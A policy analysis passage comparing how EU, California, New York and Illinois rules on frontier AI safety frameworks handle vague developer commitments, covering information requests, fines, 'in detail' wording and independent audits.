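The AI Act's duties have applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission gained the power to fine those providers a year later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, says providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS describes these duties as broadly worded, with no detail on how to comply. The Code of Practice supplies that detail, but only for companies that sign it.

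Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the AI Act;
- fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information";
- fails to comply with a measure the Commission has requested;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

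The list does not include breaking the Code or writing a vague framework, so vagueness can lead to a fine only indirectly. xAI's public framework is a useful example. It contains no risk tiers, although xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, which requires measurable ones. If the copy that xAI gave the AI Office also has none, the Commission could take these steps:

1. It concludes that xAI has not done what the Code requires, so xAI cannot use that part of the Code to show that it complies with the Act.
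2. It formally asks xAI what level of risk it accepts and how it knows when a model has exceeded that level.
3. If xAI does not answer, or answers incompletely, the Commission can fine it for that alone.
4. If xAI answers fully and it turns out to have no method, the Commission can request measures, or argue that xAI has breached its duty to assess and mitigate risk.

California's Attorney General can also demand documents, but an honest answer might end the inquiry, because SB 53 contains no separate duty to mitigate risk. In the European Union, a developer that replies "we rely on an overall judgement" could fully answer the information request and still provide evidence that it breached its duty to mitigate risk.

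The Commission began sending information requests in late August 2026. None is publicly known to have led to a fine.

It is less clear whether a vague framework could itself count as "incomplete" information. That phrase is in the same clause as the duty to answer requests, and the Commission's non-binding summary of the article refers to providers that "do not properly provide requested information or documents". If the clause covers only requested information, a framework that a company filed under the Code would not count, because the Commission had not formally requested it. The Commission could argue for a wider reading, but it would hardly need to, since it can request the missing details at any time.

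The AI Office can also ask signatories about more, because the Code requires them to justify their criteria for accepting risk as well as describe them. SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's approach. "We decide case by case" may count as a description, but it doesn't provide the justification that the Code requires.

The Code itself uses the word "appropriate", notably for the mitigations that signatories must apply. But a company that promises "appropriate mitigations" has only repeated the rule, and must still tell the AI Office what those mitigations are. The Code also defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which makes it harder for a company to give the word whatever meaning it likes. A company would struggle to call a safeguard suitable if it plainly failed to reduce the risk.

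Hedged wording also has less effect in Europe because some duties exist outside the framework. OpenAI writes in its framework that it "may" seek input from outside experts. According to CSIS, the Code requires outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the provider cannot find adequate experts. OpenAI signed the Code, so its use of "may" does not remove that requirement. If it skipped outside evaluation, the AI Office could ask which exception it was relying on.

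OpenAI could argue that good internal testing satisfied the law even if it fell short of the Code, because the AI Act does not require outside evaluation. CSIS reports that industry objected to the Code's requirement for outside evaluation because it went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework".

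The maximum EU fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, which includes almost any leading developer. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so it could punish a gap left open for two years more severely than one closed after a month.

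When setting a fine, the Commission must also take into account commitments made in codes of practice. The article does not specify whether these commitments should lower or raise the fine. Signatories presumably expect signing to help lower it, but a company that signed the Code and then ignored it would have a weak case for a reduction.

The Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and an opportunity to be heard before it imposes a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider whose framework only lacked detail would probably rewrite it as soon as the Commission raised concerns, and the Commission would have little reason to refuse the new text. The most likely result of vagueness in Europe is therefore a series of difficult questions from the Commission, which the size of the possible fine gives companies a reason to answer properly.

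### Why outsiders may see a vaguer text

The public cannot easily tell whether this is working, because signatories send the full framework to the AI Office and publish at most a summary, which is less precise. The details a company has good reason to withhold, such as how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard, are often the ones needed to check a commitment.

Close readings of OpenAI's published framework are valid for California, but for Europe the published document is only a summary. Ratings based on public documents have the same limit. A low rating shows that the public cannot check what a company will do, but the regulator may be able to.

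The AI Office can also compare the full text of a framework before and after a revision because, as Zhu notes, signatories must give it each update. An outsider who finds that two summaries match cannot conclude that the full frameworks match.

A company that gives the EU's AI Office a much more detailed text than it publishes may face a legal problem in California. SB 53 allows redactions, but the developer must generally disclose and justify them. Suppose a company files numerical thresholds with the AI Office but publishes only the phrase "acceptable levels" in California, without marking a redaction. It could not argue that it had no settled approach to describe. The Attorney General would have a fairly strong case that the published framework was incomplete, but would first have to learn that the two texts differed.

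### New York's two extra words

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the original required a "safety and security protocol" in which a developer had to specify its protections against critical harm, detail its testing procedures and designate senior compliance staff. The amended law requires a "frontier AI framework", the term SB 53 uses.

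The ten subjects that the framework must cover are also the same as California's. The difference is in the words that introduce them:

| Law | What the framework must do |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | It "describes how" the developer "approaches" the ten subjects |
| RAISE Act | It "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them |

"Handles" is slightly more demanding than "approaches", because it suggests what a company does rather than its general attitude. "In detail" matters more, because New York's legislature copied so much of SB 53 that a court would probably assume it added these words for a reason. The amended text, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, includes a finding that not all developers provide "consistent and sufficient" information, which supports a strict reading.

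New York's extra wording could require OpenAI to say more about its use of outside experts. Even if OpenAI's current section on them satisfies California's law, it would be hard to call it a detailed account of how the company handles outside assessment, because it does not explain who decides to consult experts or when. A company that publishes one framework for the whole country would have to satisfy New York's wording, so that wording could also improve what Californians read.

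However, in New York as in California, a developer can give details without committing itself to a course of action. For example, it could write, "Our head of safety reads the internal test results, considers the cost and delay of an outside assessment, and may decide against one." That sentence is fairly detailed, but the developer could decide either way about an outside assessment without breaking it.

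A developer could also object that "in detail" sets no measurable standard. New York has a better answer than California because its Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and authorises it to adopt rules to implement the law. The office could use a rule to explain what a detailed description must contain, which would give developers fair warning. The office may also consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. California's legislature removed a comparable rulemaking power from SB 53 before passing the bill.

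The office itself has little power to punish a vague framework. It can levy a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file a statement about its ownership and contacts, or files a false one. The state's Attorney General must sue to penalize a developer whose framework falls short. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment reduced these limits from $10 million and $30 million.

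New York may also find it harder to get evidence. CSIS notes that legislators removed whistleblower protections that were in an earlier version of the bill, and calls this a missed opportunity. These protections matter especially for loosely worded promises, because only an employee or an internal record can usually show that a company never meant to run a test it said it "may" run.

### What an auditor in Illinois could conclude

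Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's weaker wording. From 1 January 2028, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" the ten subjects. Illinois therefore requires no more detail than California, but it also requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent compliance audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to do so. Legislators in California and New York had considered similar requirements but dropped them.

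The audits also begin in 2028. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may impose security rules, such as restricting note-taking or requiring the auditor to read documents at the developer's premises.

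The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks. That section requires a developer to publish a framework describing its approach and to comply with it. The auditor must therefore judge whether the description is detailed enough to satisfy the Act, as well as whether the developer followed the framework. No court appears to have settled how much detail is enough, even for California. Auditors may reach different answers, and a developer would have a reason to hire one who accepts less detail.

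The second check is where a phrase like "where appropriate" causes trouble. Suppose a framework states, "We run test X where appropriate", and the developer releases six models in a year but runs the test on only two. What the auditor can conclude depends on the records for the other four:

| What the records show | What the auditor could reasonably report |
|---|---|
| Staff wrote down a sensible reason for each omission | The developer complied |
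| Staff judged the test appropriate, but managers skipped it | A material deviation from the framework |
| Staff gave contradictory reasons for similar models | Possible non-compliance, and a weakness in internal controls |
| Nobody recorded a decision | No clear breach, but no way to confirm compliance either |

The last case is probably the most important, because a company that writes "where appropriate" without a procedure behind it is likely to have no records. The Act requires audits to be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards. Under such standards, an auditor should generally work from criteria clear enough for another competent auditor to reach a similar conclusion. "Where appropriate" is not that clear, so the auditor might refuse to give any conclusion on the sentence.

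The most useful part of the report for the auditor may instead be the "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls. There, an auditor who cannot say that the developer broke its promise can still say that nobody was responsible for deciding when the test was appropriate. Even this criticism would be difficult if the wording were "we may run test X", because the developer could say that it never promised to consider the test each time.

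An auditor cannot make a developer rewrite its framework. The Act provides for recommendations on how to ensure compliance where the auditor finds deviations. If a framework is so loose that the developer cannot deviate from it, the auditor may have nothing to recommend. The phrase "substantially complied" also gives the auditor some discretion, so a developer could break a minor promise and still get a favourable report.

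Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Act gives these two offices access only to a redacted version, although the National Law Review writes that they receive the full reports. However, the Act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so its drafters may have expected officials to obtain one occasionally.

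These reports could help an Attorney General challenge a vague framework, because an auditor's finding that it lacks usable thresholds would be evidence from someone who had seen the company's records. They could also help the developer, which could cite a finding of substantial compliance as evidence that its reading of the framework was reasonable.

Yearly audits could make the wording clearer or vaguer. Auditors will probably press for clearer text, since unclear text makes their work harder and exposes them to criticism. But an audit also increases the chance that someone will notice a broken promise, which gives a company's lawyers another reason to replace "will" with "may". The law would do more to discourage this if auditors had to list the commitments they could not test.

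Illinois sets the same maximum penalties as New York. An Illinois General Assembly text from before the bill's final passage also makes it a violation not to have the required audit. The Attorney General must still sue before a critical audit report can lead to a penalty.

There may also be too few people who can do this work. The 2028 date leaves roughly a year and a half to build up the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Singer and colleagues argue in their Carnegie report that California, too, will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

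### The four regimes compared

Federal law could change the American rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the New York and California laws could be prime targets under an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would set a uniform national standard. According to the National Law Review, the bill would require risk-management frameworks and independent audits, so a national law would not necessarily remove the checks that Illinois has added.

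For now, the European Union is best equipped to deal with vague wording, because it makes specific demands, its regulator has the full text, and its fines are large. New York improves on California by requiring more detail, and Illinois does so through its choice of who checks.

| Regime | Detail required | Who checks | What vagueness can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A description of how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | The Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation if the framework is too thin to comply; nothing for a hedge alone |
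| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | For signatories, justified criteria for accepting risk, measurable tiers and safeguards for each tier | The AI Office, which receives the full text | Formal questions, then up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for an incomplete answer or a breach of the Act |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | A description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects | The Attorney General; a state office can write rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, if the framework lacks the required detail |
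| Illinois, SB 315, from 2028 | The same as California | A private auditor every year, and the Attorney General | A critical public report; up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, if the framework is too thin to comply |
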